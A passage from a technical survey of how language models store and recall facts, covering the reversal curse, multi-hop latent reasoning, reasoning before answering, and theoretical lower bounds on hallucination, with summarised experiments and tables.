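change in Y(Oasis, Boardwalk) = η α (1 − p(Oasis))

With η = 1, an attention weight of 0.5 and an initial probability of 0.1 for "Oasis", the entry Y(Oasis, Boardwalk) rises by 0.45. If the gap in a reverse question gives "Boardwalk" an attention weight of 0.4, the score of "Oasis" rises by 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18, although the model has never trained on that word order. Next-token training on the same sentence predicts "Boardwalk" from "Oasis", so it raises Y(Boardwalk, Oasis) and leaves Y(Oasis, Boardwalk) unchanged.

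The stored entry is useful only if the gap also attends to B when B is on the other side. Jeon and colleagues calculated how strongly the attention scores in the two arrangements correlate. If the model uses RoPE and B is at distance Δ from the gap in both arrangements, the expected correlation is at least the average of cos(2Δθ) over the speeds θ at which RoPE rotates different parts of the vectors. This lower bound is at least 0.337 for distances up to 50 tokens. The result depends on an assumption about how keys vary relative to queries, which they describe as an idealisation and not a property of real models. With ALiBi, another way of encoding position, distance only adds a constant to each score, so the correlation is exactly 1.

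They tested this on one-layer models trained to restore a lower-case letter from the matching capital, which always came later in the sequence. In the test, the capital came first. The table gives accuracy in percent for sequences of 10 and 20 tokens.

| Position encoding | Trained order, 10 | Reverse, 10 | Trained order, 20 | Reverse, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned vector added to each token | 98.3 | 11.5 | 97.8 | 27.8 |
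| RoPE | 99.3 | 43.1 | 97.4 | 55.7 |
| ALiBi | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

A next-token model scored almost 100% in the trained order and 0% in reverse. The three masked models had the same objective and bidirectional attention, so the differences between them must come from how they encoded position. This is good evidence that the objective alone doesn't explain the transfer. However, the sequences contained no word for the relation, and the matching letter was always the right answer, so a model that reversed everything would have done just as well.

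### Fine-tuning LLaDA and Dream in one direction

Jeon and colleagues also fine-tuned large models on real facts in one direction only. The table shows the models' percentage accuracy in the untrained direction.

| Facts in training | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent to child | 48.3 | 50.0 | 15.9 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Child to parent | 43.7 | 54.0 | 6.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
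| T-REx | 81.5 | 35.0 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

In the trained direction, LLaDA scored 77% to 92%, Dream 62% to 83%, and the two Qwen models 89% to 100%. Qwen3.5 is a recent model trained to reason, so newer next-token models still have the problem when they are trained on a fact in only one order. Since the facts are real, the models may have learned some of the correct reverse answers in earlier training.

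In LLaDA, the attention scores from the gap to the visible name correlated positively between the two arrangements. The weight changes that would improve forward and reverse predictions also pointed in similar directions, and the probability of the right reverse answer rose steadily during forward-only training. These patterns were weaker and less regular in Dream, possibly because it started from the weights of a next-token model.

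These measurements agree with the theory but don't show that a deep model has a shared entry like Y(A, B). The theory leaves out MLP layers, but Guo and colleagues found that early MLP layers do much of the lookup in LLaDA, including when the subject is hidden and the object is visible. A similar argument might apply to those layers, since they don't receive a separate position signal either, but attention in the first layer has already mixed in information from other words. Nobody has worked out how the mechanism would work in a model with many layers.

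### The subject has to be a target

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested which predictions a model must be trained to make before it can answer reverse questions. Their training data contained many facts in both directions and others only in the forward direction. They tested the models on the reverse of these forward-only facts. They compared masked-token training with a method for next-token models in which the model reads a copy of the sentence with gaps, then the complete sentence, and only the complete sentence counts towards the loss. If A is missing from the copy and B isn't, the model has to predict A after seeing B.

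| Facts | Masked-token | Next-token with masked copy | Either, with A never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

Ordinary next-token training scored close to zero. When A was never hidden, the other two methods fell to 0%. In the masked-copy method, the model still wrote A in the complete sentence, but it could copy A from the version with gaps.

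The percentages don't show that masked-token training is better than the masked-copy method. For the two sets in English, the researchers used masked-token training with BERT-Large and the masked-copy method with the much larger Gemma 3 4B. These models also differ in architecture and earlier training. The researchers trained models from scratch for both methods only in the test with abstract symbols, where the scores were almost equal.

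In another test, masked-token training hid A and the relation but never B. The model then scored 0% when asked for B given A, although it had seen B in every training sentence. Using a token as a clue therefore doesn't teach the model to produce it. This matches the storage formula, in which an entry increases only when its first token is the target.

### Whether the two directions share an entry

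Coda-Forno and colleagues then asked whether the successful models store a fact once or twice. For 20 facts, they recorded the activations inside the MLP layers at the position of the answer, both when the model had to produce B from A and when it had to produce A from B. If the model used one stored fact for both questions, the two sets of activations should be more similar than those for unrelated facts. The two sets were far apart with both training methods.

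Activations can be far apart and still be connected by a fixed transformation. The researchers therefore subtracted the activations for the reverse of a fact from those for the fact itself, and did the same for pairs of different facts. They then trained a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of difference apart. With the masked-copy method, it couldn't distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. With masked-token training, it mostly couldn't distinguish them from pairs of facts about the same subject. The researchers conclude that the models behave as if they had learned a fact and its reverse as separate entries, but say that a linear test can't rule out a non-linear link.

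This conclusion seems to contradict Jeon and colleagues, whose explanation depends on a shared entry. But the two papers are comparing different things:

| Prompt | Visible | Target | Stored entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is ___ | A | B | Y(B, A) |
| ___ is B | B | A | Y(A, B) |
| B is ___ | B | A | Y(A, B) |

Jeon and colleagues argue that the last two prompts share an entry, because both require predicting A from B. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the first and last prompts, which have different entries in Jeon and colleagues' model too. A model can therefore have one entry for each direction of prediction and use each in either word order. Next-token training on "A is B" fills in only Y(B, A), while masked training fills in both entries.

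Two of Coda-Forno and colleagues' results fit the storage account less well. On the simplest version of that account, hiding only A during training should be enough. In their test with abstract symbols, this was true for the masked-copy method, but masked-token training succeeded reliably only when it hid both A and B. Position encoding could be part of the reason, since transfer in Jeon and colleagues' one-layer models was poor when position affected the values.

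The models' completions also depended on the relation. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", the models never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp". A table with one entry per pair of tokens would raise the score of "femp" regardless of the relation, so real models must combine the relation with the visible name. A direct test would compare the activations for "___ is B" and "B is ___" in the same model. If these activations were no more similar than those for unrelated facts, that would cast doubt on the shared entry.

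### Names that do not stand for one thing

Adding the missing prediction lets a model answer reverse questions, but it doesn't explain why next-token models fail to learn the general rule. These models see huge numbers of facts in both orders, so they could in principle work out that "wife of" reverses to "husband of". *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) argues that they fail because transformers don't bind what they learn about an entity into a single concept.

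Wang and Sun's main evidence is a case in which next-token models do learn to reverse facts. They gave each entity and relation its own learned vector instead of a name made of tokens, and trained ordinary transformers on six pairs of inverse relations. Some entities appeared in facts in both directions, and a separate group appeared in only one. On the missing reversals for that second group, the models scored between 0.81 and 0.98 on the ranking scale that Ravfogel and colleagues used for their probes, where 1 is perfect. When Wang and Sun instead gave the entities two-token names that partly overlapped, like people's first names and surnames, accuracy fell to 0.0%, regardless of model depth.

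This is a problem for any account based only on the training objective. In the version without names, the models were never trained to predict A from B in the tested facts either, yet they could do it. A likely reason is that each entity had a single vector, used both as input and as a possible answer. Learning that B is the answer to a question about A would then also change the model's input when B appears in a question. In Zhu and colleagues' proof, the weights from B and the weights to B are separate, so this can't happen.

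Wang and Sun propose two reasons why names make it harder to recall a fact in the reverse direction. The first is inconsistency. The model represents an entity in its lower layers when reading the name and in its upper layers when predicting it, and the two representations need not match. The second is entanglement. If an MLP layer has activations α for one name and β for another, an update meant for one entity also changes the other in proportion to α · β. Similar keys in an associative memory interfere in the same way.

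To test the first idea, they trained a model to predict a vector for the next entity instead of its name, using the vectors that the lower layers produce when processing names. This model could reverse facts, but it became worse with more layers and more overlap between names, as expected from the second idea. Replacing the last MLP layer of the name-processing part with a memory layer that keeps different names separate improved the model considerably, while making the network wider helped only a little. The memory layer didn't help an ordinary next-token model, so consistent representations seem to be necessary before it can help.

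These designs work only because the researchers knew where in the network each entity's vector would be and that each name belonged to exactly one entity. Neither is true of ordinary text, where many names are ambiguous. The experiments also used artificial facts, so they don't establish that poor binding causes the reversal curse in large models.

Wang and Sun object that reverse training and masking sidestep the problem, because they leave the two directions stored separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues found evidence of this separate storage, at least for linear structure. Separate storage may be good enough for someone who only needs the right answer to a reverse question. But correcting the fact in one direction could leave the other unchanged. For example, a model that has learned a new venue for the first Oasis gig might still answer "Oasis" when asked which band played its first gig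 at the old venue.

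## Recall that takes several steps: chained facts and reasoning before the answer

The question "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" joins two facts, (x, wife, y) and (y, mother, z), but names only x. To answer immediately, a model has to retrieve y, then use it to look up z in the remaining layers. Researchers call this a two-hop question and y the bridge entity.

The order of the layers matters because a forward pass never returns to an earlier layer. Suppose the weights that link y to her mother are all in layers 5 to 10. If the model doesn't identify y until layer 12, it has already passed the layers it needs for the second lookup. Writing y's name before the answer avoids this problem, because the name then becomes part of the input and passes through all the layers, starting from the first.

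A model can answer a two-step question correctly without making both lookups. If asked for the city of the club where Oasis played their first gig, it can answer "Manchester" because the band comes from there, without recalling that the club was the Boardwalk. The training text may also state the combined fact outright. Researchers therefore have to look inside the model or control what it has learned.

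### Finding the bridge entity inside the network

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for each step separately in three LLaMA-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

To test the first step, identifying the singer, researchers took the vector at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and converted it into probabilities for the vocabulary. They checked whether Stevie Wonder's name scored higher than it did when the prompt mentioned "the singer of 'Thriller'" instead. In the smallest model, it did for up to 71% of prompts, compared with 50% by chance. To test the second step, recalling the singer's mother, they altered the vector to raise the name's score and checked whether the model's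 predictions moved towards those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened about 60% of the time.

Prompts passed both tests about 40% of the time, against 25% by chance. This is close to 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, the rate expected if the two steps were unrelated, so the average gives little evidence that the second step depends on the first. For up to 23% of question types, however, more than 80% of the prompts passed both tests. Larger models improved at the first step but not at the second.

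Biran, Gottesman and colleagues measured when each answer appears in *Hopping Too Late* (2024). They compared two-hop questions that six models answered correctly with others that the models got wrong despite knowing both facts. One prompt was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which leads through John Lennon to Yoko Ono. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped a prompt if the model still answered correctly when either the song or the word "performer" was removed. To read a vector, they inserted it into another prompt that listed names with short descriptions, then checked which name the model wrote next.

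In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first became readable at the song's title at layer 8.9 on average, and the final answer at the end of the prompt at layer 13.5. For questions the model got wrong, these averages were 11.9 and 17.2. Biran and colleagues suggest that the second lookup sometimes starts too late, in layers that no longer hold the fact it needs. The timing evidence is mixed, since the bridge entity appeared later in wrong cases in only four of the six models.

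They tested the idea more directly with back-patching, which copies a vector from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position and lets the model continue, so that it can use the layers in between again. For up to 66% of the questions a model had got wrong, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. This figure overstates how often the method would work in practice, because a 32-layer model offers 496 pairs of layers and the researchers needed to know the answer to tell which pair worked.

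### Facts learned separately

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned models on invented facts to rule out answers memorised from training text. The facts formed 693 chains, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a birth city, as in "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 chains, training also included the two-hop question with its answer, so the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, the models saw only the two separate facts, each in 30 wordings.

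All four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, learned the separate facts and answered the new two-hop questions well when they could write out the steps. Without writing out the steps, they did no better than chance. The two open models assigned the right cities no higher probability than cities taken at random from other questions.

The order of storage can't be the whole explanation. If it were, about half the chains should have worked, because their first fact would by chance be in an earlier layer than their second. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama by training the first facts into layers 0–12 and the second facts into layers 12–24, but accuracy didn't improve. Adding a training objective that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity internally didn't improve accuracy either.

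Llama could combine two invented facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, and it could also combine an invented fact with a real one. To test the second ability, researchers taught it only the invented facts, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, then asked who created that language or when it was released. It answered about 20% of these questions correctly without writing any steps. It knew only about 65% of the real facts, so its success rate on questions it could have answered was probably closer to 30%. No training text connects the fictional people to the languages' creators or release dates, so the model must have combined the facts itself.

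Balesni and colleagues found the difference between the two experiments surprising, but studies of small models suggest a reason for it. Wang and colleagues reported in 2024 that a small transformer can learn two-hop recall if training continues for a long time, although the skill doesn't extend to every kind of new question. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, used a similar set-up to find out which questions fail. They trained an eight-layer model from scratch on every single fact, but used only some of those facts in two-hop examples. They then tested new combinations:

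| First fact used in two-hop training | Second fact used in two-hop training | Result after long training |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect accuracy |
| No | Yes | Partial improvement, arriving later |
| Yes | No | Near chance |
| No | No | Near chance |

The outcome therefore depends on the second fact. In two-step questions, the model had identified the bridge entity by layer 5, and the upper layers had to look up the second fact. When the model trained on a single fact, the lower layers had already retrieved the answer by layer 5. The upper layers only had to turn it into an output, which a linear map could reproduce almost perfectly, so they never learned to look up facts that appeared in training only on their own.

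Zhang and colleagues then made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so both halves of the pass used the same weights. This model succeeded in all four cases. The same facts were now available for the second lookup, much as they are when a vector is patched back by hand.

These results fit the experiments on Llama. When only one fact was real, it was always the second, and the model had probably learned from ordinary text to use it after an indirect description. When both facts were invented, the second had appeared only on its own. If this explanation is right, the model should fail to combine a real first fact with an invented second one, but Balesni and colleagues didn't test that combination.

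Large models may use several routes at once. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), whom Balesni and colleagues cite, traced computations inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found two-hop circuits alongside shortcuts.

### Longer chains in recent models

Recent open models still combine facts from memory unreliably when they have to answer immediately. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested 15 of these models on questions that chain together up to six facts from Wikidata, such as the two-fact question "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" They removed chains with obvious shortcuts, such as a direct link between the first and last entities, and tested each model only on chains whose facts it could recall individually.

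With reasoning switched off, the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-fact questions from memory, and at most 12% of questions that needed four or more facts. When the prompt stated the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 similar chains, the same models correctly answered every two-fact question, at least 94% of three-fact questions, and 4% to 29% of six-fact questions.

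Models probably did better with facts in the prompt because attention can search the prompt directly, without first retrieving each fact from an MLP layer. Having the facts in both the prompt and memory helped most with long chains. When the prompt used the real names, so that the models could also draw on memory, accuracy on chains of six facts was 36% to 71%.

Models can struggle to combine facts even when the prompt states them. Detkov and colleagues also gave three models a random network of 50 to 60 points as a list of links. The models could nearly always name a point one link away from a given start, but could name one exactly two links away only 9% to 40% of the time. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, part 4.2, found a similar weakness after training models with up to 8 billion parameters from scratch on up to 1 trillion tokens. The prompts gave three people's birth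 years and said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three. When asked for the birth year of one of the other three, the best models were right about half the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

### What a chain costs with and without intermediate text

Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how large a transformer must be to answer a query that chains k relations. They used the same setting as in their analysis of single facts, with N subjects and R relations, except that every object is also a subject, so a chain can continue from any object.

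They give two ways to answer immediately, both with k layers. In the first, every layer has an MLP wide enough to look up any of the NR facts, and each layer takes one step along the chain. In the second, the subject's embedding contains the answer to every chain that starts from that subject. For questions with two relations, x's embedding would have to hold R² answers, including his wife's mother and his mother's wife. For k relations, it would have to hold Rᵏ.

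With chain of thought, one layer is enough. The model outputs the first object as a token, then retrieves the next object from that token's embedding. Each embedding needs to hold only its own subject's R objects, as in the structured storage of single facts. The table shows how the sizes grow, with approximate values for a million subjects, ten relations and chains of four. It omits constant factors and uses base-2 logarithms.

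| Method | Layers | Embedding dimension | MLP width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer, lookup in every layer | k = 4 | k + log N + log R ≈ 27 | NR = 10,000,000 |
| Immediate answer, all chains in the embedding | k = 4 | Rᵏ log N + k ≈ 200,000 | Rᵏ log N ≈ 200,000 |
| Chain of thought | 1 | R log N + k ≈ 200 | R log N ≈ 200 |

Ravfogel and colleagues also proved a minimum for how much information a model must store to answer immediately, however it is designed. If one embedding holds fewer than R bits, the number of bits in the attention and MLP weights must grow at least as fast as N log N. This requirement disappears only when one embedding holds more than about Rᵏ bits. Between these extremes, the proven minimum is about N/Rᵏ, but the researchers suspect that the true minimum is higher.

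As with single facts, this reduces computation but not storage, because the embedding table still needs a row for each subject. Any model has to store NR facts somewhere, so the first method needs extra storage only because it keeps a full copy in each of the k layers. A real model is unlikely to store every fact in that many layers, which would explain why a second lookup can come too late.

To see whether training finds such solutions, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer models with 256 dimensions on facts about 2,048 subjects. Models that wrote the intermediate objects were nearly perfect even with 16 relations and chains of four, while models that answered immediately did much worse as the number of relations or the chain length grew. This comparison overstates the benefit of chain of thought, because the models that answer immediately have k layers in the theory but had only one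 in the experiment.

Some questions need more than retrieval even though they don't chain facts, such as which of two people was born earlier. Ravfogel and colleagues cite part 3.2 of Allen-Zhu and Li's series as finding that even simple operations on stored facts take more capacity than retrieving them.

### Reasoning before a single fact

Reasoning can also help with questions that need only one lookup, such as "Who is the author of this book?" In the WikiProfile tests, thinking let models recall many facts that they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. The explanations above don't account for this. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) investigated the cause using three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Each model has the same weights in both modes, so any difference must come from how it uses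 them.

The experiment used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which uses fixed templates. The EntityQuestions sample covered products' manufacturers, musicians' record labels, books' authors and people's spouses, all of which have many possible answers. The models answered each question 100 times in each mode.

The main measure was pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. It separates facts that a model occasionally produces from facts it almost never produces. In 100 independent attempts, a right answer with a 2% chance on each attempt will appear at least once 87% of the time, compared with 1% of the time for one with a 0.01% chance.

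Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and the gain often grew as k increased. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k. Models that recalled less without reasoning gained more from it.

Reasoning before the answer doesn't seem to help recall mainly by breaking questions into steps. SimpleQA-Verified labels some questions as needing reasoning or several steps, and reasoning didn't help more with these than with the others. There were few of them, so a moderate difference could have been missed, but about 90% of the questions needed only one step, and reasoning still helped with those.

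### Extra computation and related facts

Reasoning text might help because of what it contains, or because producing it gives the model more computation. To separate the two, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the original length, and had the model answer with this filler in its context. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Including the sentence only once helped less, so the improvement didn't come just from running the model in reasoning mode.

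On SimpleQA-Verified, adding filler improved results up to about 2,048 tokens, after which they declined. No amount of filler matched real reasoning across the whole range of k, but the difference was small on a single attempt. Accuracy with real reasoning was 27.9% and 56.9% on slightly reduced versions of the two question sets, so filler seems to account for most of the improvement in single-attempt accuracy.

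The researchers describe extra tokens as a way around the depth limit of a single pass. Fixed filler can't get around the limit the way chain of thought does in Ravfogel and colleagues' proof, because the next token is already decided and so can't carry an upper layer's result back to the first layer. Filler adds positions where the model can compute in parallel, but it doesn't add layers between the question and the answer. It may therefore help a model search for one fact without helping it use that fact as the subject of the next lookup.

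To test the effect of the reasoning's content, Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from Gemini's reasoning. They removed anything that repeated the question or stated an answer to it, right or wrong, then gave the model the remaining list with reasoning switched off. The list recovered most of the pass@k gain and worked much better than filler of the same length. In reasoning mode, replacing the reasoning text with the list matched full reasoning on EntityQuestions and used far fewer tokens.

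In one example, Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemini to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, it answered "Jitari Malla", and with filler text in place of reasoning, it named the seventh king. When given the facts from its own reasoning, which listed the earlier kings, it correctly named Birendra. They call this factual priming, by analogy with how thinking of one concept makes related ones easier for people to remember.

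A simpler explanation for this example is that reasoning may rebuild the kind of context in which the fact is encoded, since a list of nine kings in order resembles text from which the model could have learned the tenth. This would also fit the WikiProfile results.

### False facts along the way

The model generates the facts that prime its answer, so they can be wrong. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini with web search to check every fact in 100 reasoning texts for each question. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the texts with only true facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

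Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared texts about the same question. The gap in accuracy became much smaller but didn't disappear. In a plot of accuracy with false facts against accuracy without them, the fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no gap. This comparison still doesn't show that the false facts caused the wrong answers, because a poor attempt at recall could lead to both. Inserting false facts into otherwise good reasoning would be a better test.

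Whatever the cause of this connection, choosing only reasoning texts whose facts all passed the check would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. But this requires many attempts per question and a search engine, which could often find the answer directly.

### More guesses or better recall

Giving the model without reasoning up to 100 attempts didn't close the gap. This suggests that the benefit of reasoning doesn't come only from making several guesses before choosing one, even though reasoning texts often list candidate answers.

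That result alone isn't decisive. If each reasoning text contained ten candidates, 100 attempts with reasoning would cover up to 1,000 guesses. Answers without reasoning may also vary less, so 100 of them could contain only a few different names. The other experiments are harder to explain by the number of guesses. The filler contained no guesses but still raised accuracy on a single attempt. In a stricter version of the priming experiment, Gekhman and colleagues removed every fact that mentioned the right answer or the model's own answer, and the list still worked better than filler.

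Guessing probably contributes something, though, because when a candidate answer is already in the text, the model only has to recognise it. Removing every mention of the answer made the list less effective, even though the original list had never identified it as the answer.

### Training a model to search its memory

Developers usually train reasoning with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, asked whether models trained this way also reason well when recalling facts, and found room for improvement. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised recall by an average of 0.8 percentage points across four models and two sets of factual questions,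 but lowered the mathematics scores of three of the four models.

They then trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on quiz questions from TriviaQA. The model made eight attempts at each question. An exact answer earned 1 point and a longer answer that contained the right one earned 0.5, with a small penalty for the wrong format. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly. The middle column is for ordinary fine-tuning, which used reasoning texts from the original model that had led to right answers.

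| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned on its own successes | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1 | 63.8 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 30.7 | 31.5 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA (questions that join facts) | 25.5 | 26.0 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

Another model first extracted a single answer from each response, so that the tested model could not score well by listing many answers. A stricter measure, exact match with the reference answer, rose from 36.5% to 63.6% on TriviaQA. Much of that increase must come from learning to answer briefly, since the more lenient measure rose by only 9.9 points.

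The improvement was much smaller on questions from other sources, and on SimpleQA it wasn't statistically significant. Some of the gain on TriviaQA may therefore come from learning what its questions are like.

It is also unclear what the model learned to do differently. Its reasoning grew only from an average of 94 tokens to 107, and Ma and Hewitt saw no consistent improvement in its quality. Where training turned a wrong answer into a right one, the model often stated the right answer earlier. Ma and Hewitt point out that reasoning can help the model recall a fact without making sense to a reader. But the same results would appear if training had mainly improved the model's first guess, and the experiment can't fully distinguish that from better use of reasoning.

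## What a model predicts when the fact was not learned

Training requires a model to give every possible completion a probability, even when it never learned the relevant fact. If it hasn't learned where a band made its debut, it spreads the probability over venues that fit the sentence, so whichever one it writes looks like an answer. Researchers call a plausible but false statement of this kind a hallucination.

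### An unknown birthday

Suppose the words "her birthday is" in training text are followed by a date 98% of the time and by "not known" 2% of the time. For a person whose birthday the model never saw, with all 365 dates equally likely, the model minimizes its expected loss by giving "not known" a probability of 2% and each date 0.98/365, or about 0.27%. A program that samples from this distribution writes a wrong date 97.7% of the time.

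A model that always picks the most likely token can still make up a date. "Not known" is more likely than any single date, but the model chooses its answer one token at a time. If the month comes first, "August" has a probability of 8.3%, compared with 2% for "not", and after "August" the most likely next token is a day.

People who don't know a birthday rarely write a sentence about it, so ordinary text contains few examples of declining to answer. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, note that a model is unlikely to break off a sentence with an admission of ignorance if its training text contains none. A model may give a wrong answer even when told to respond only if it knows. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times with that instruction, and it gave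 three different wrong dates.

### The minimum rate of invented facts

Kalai and Vempala proved a lower limit on such errors under conditions that should make them rare: every training statement is true, each document contains at most one, and the model writes without a prompt. The proof covers arbitrary facts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, which no rule can derive from other facts. It assumes that false statements of the same kind greatly outnumber true ones, and that the training text gives no reason to favour one unseen statement over another.

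It also considers how well the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. A language model is calibrated, in this sense, if the statements it generates with a given probability occur in real text with that probability on average. The argument then has three steps:

1. Some facts in future text will be missing from the training text. An estimate devised by Alan Turing puts their share at the fraction of training statements that appear exactly once. The reason is that a statement set aside from the training text is new to the rest only if it appeared once.
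2. A calibrated model gives unseen statements about that much probability in total. If it gave them none, it would be treating as impossible a group of statements that keeps turning up.
3. Nearly all plausible unseen statements are false, and the model can't tell which ones are true, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements.

With n training statements, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

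share of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n

If 30% of a million training statements appear only once, and there are 100,000 possible false statements for every true one, at least 29% of the statements a perfectly calibrated model generates will be false.

The errors in this proof concern facts that never appeared in the training data. The proof uses the facts that appeared once only to estimate how many never appeared, and the limit holds even if the model memorises every training statement. Real models may do worse, since Chang and colleagues found that they quickly lose much of what they gain from a single exposure.

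Kalai and Vempala also describe a nearly calibrated model whose error rate doesn't exceed the share of facts seen once, so their premises can't yield a much higher minimum error rate. The model repeats memorised facts most of the time and otherwise picks unseen statements at random. Their argument doesn't explain errors about facts that appear many times, such as the titles of published articles. Models do invent article titles, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause.

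*Innovation* (2026) points out that this framework defines a true statement as one that the source of the training documents can produce. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore hallucinate if it stated something correct that Wikipedia leaves out, but repeating one of Wikipedia's mistakes would not count as an error.

### Generating answers and judging them

Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". They compare generation with a classification test, in which half the responses are valid ones drawn from the training distribution and half are random errors. The model's own probabilities serve as the classifier, which accepts a response if its probability is above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. For a single prompt,

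error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when classifying − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid responses. δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted responses and their total probability in the training distribution.

Every error the classifier accepts has a probability above 1/E, so the model must generate it fairly often. If the classifier rejects valid responses that are common in training text, a calibrated model must give the rejected responses the same total probability as they have in that text. There are only V valid responses, and each rejected one has a probability of at most 1/E, so little of this total can go to them and the rest goes to errors.

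In the birthday example, E is 364 and V is 2, because the valid answers are the right date and "not known". The threshold is 0.275%, slightly above the 0.268% probability that the model gives each date. The classifier therefore accepts "not known" and rejects every date, including the right one. The right date makes up 98% of the valid half of the test, so the classifier's error rate is 49%. δ is zero, because "not known" has a probability of 2% in both the model and the training text. By the formula, the model must generate a wrong date at least 97.5% of the time, and the actual rate is 97.7%.

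For a large set of arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues again base the lower limit on errors on the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer only once. Suppose this share is 20% for birthdays in 100 million training examples. A calibrated model then gets at least about 18% of birthday questions wrong, if the questions are as varied as those in training. The earlier formula is almost useless for birthdays because it subtracts 82 percentage points when there are 364 false dates for each true one.

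Neither result depends on predicting tokens from left to right, so the limits also apply to a masked diffusion model if its probabilities for whole responses are calibrated.

### Calibration and the option to abstain

The cross-entropy loss gives a reason to expect calibration. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probabilities of all accepted responses by the same factor, then rescaling all the probabilities so they sum to one. They show that δ is the size of the loss's slope with respect to this factor when the factor is 1. If δ isn't zero, some small change in the factor lowers the loss, so a model flexible enough to make that change should learn it. They also cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. This supports the argument only indirectly, because calibration is much easier when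 choosing among four options than when generating free text.

A model could avoid the errors in both proofs by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues agree, and say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been trained only to predict text. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise responds "I don't know" makes no such errors, but it is poorly calibrated. If the model in the birthday example always answered "not known", it would never be wrong, but δ would be 0.98 because that response appears in the training text only 2% of the time.

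"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that hallucinations persist after further training partly because of how developers grade models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it reviewed give no credit for "I don't know", so even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, improves the expected score. The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. With a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, and a random birthday guess loses 0.99 points on average.

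### Facts seen but stored imperfectly

A model with too little room can also be wrong about facts it has seen. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, consider N questions, each with one of K equally likely answers. A learner sees the answers to M of them, keeps at most B bits about those answers, and must then answer a question picked at random from all N. They prove that

error rate ≥ (M/N) × d(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

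The part after the plus sign comes from guessing the answers to questions the learner never saw. The part before it comes from imperfect storage, where d(r) is the lowest possible error rate with r bits per fact. Rate-distortion theory, which Shannon founded, gives d(r) as the smallest D for which

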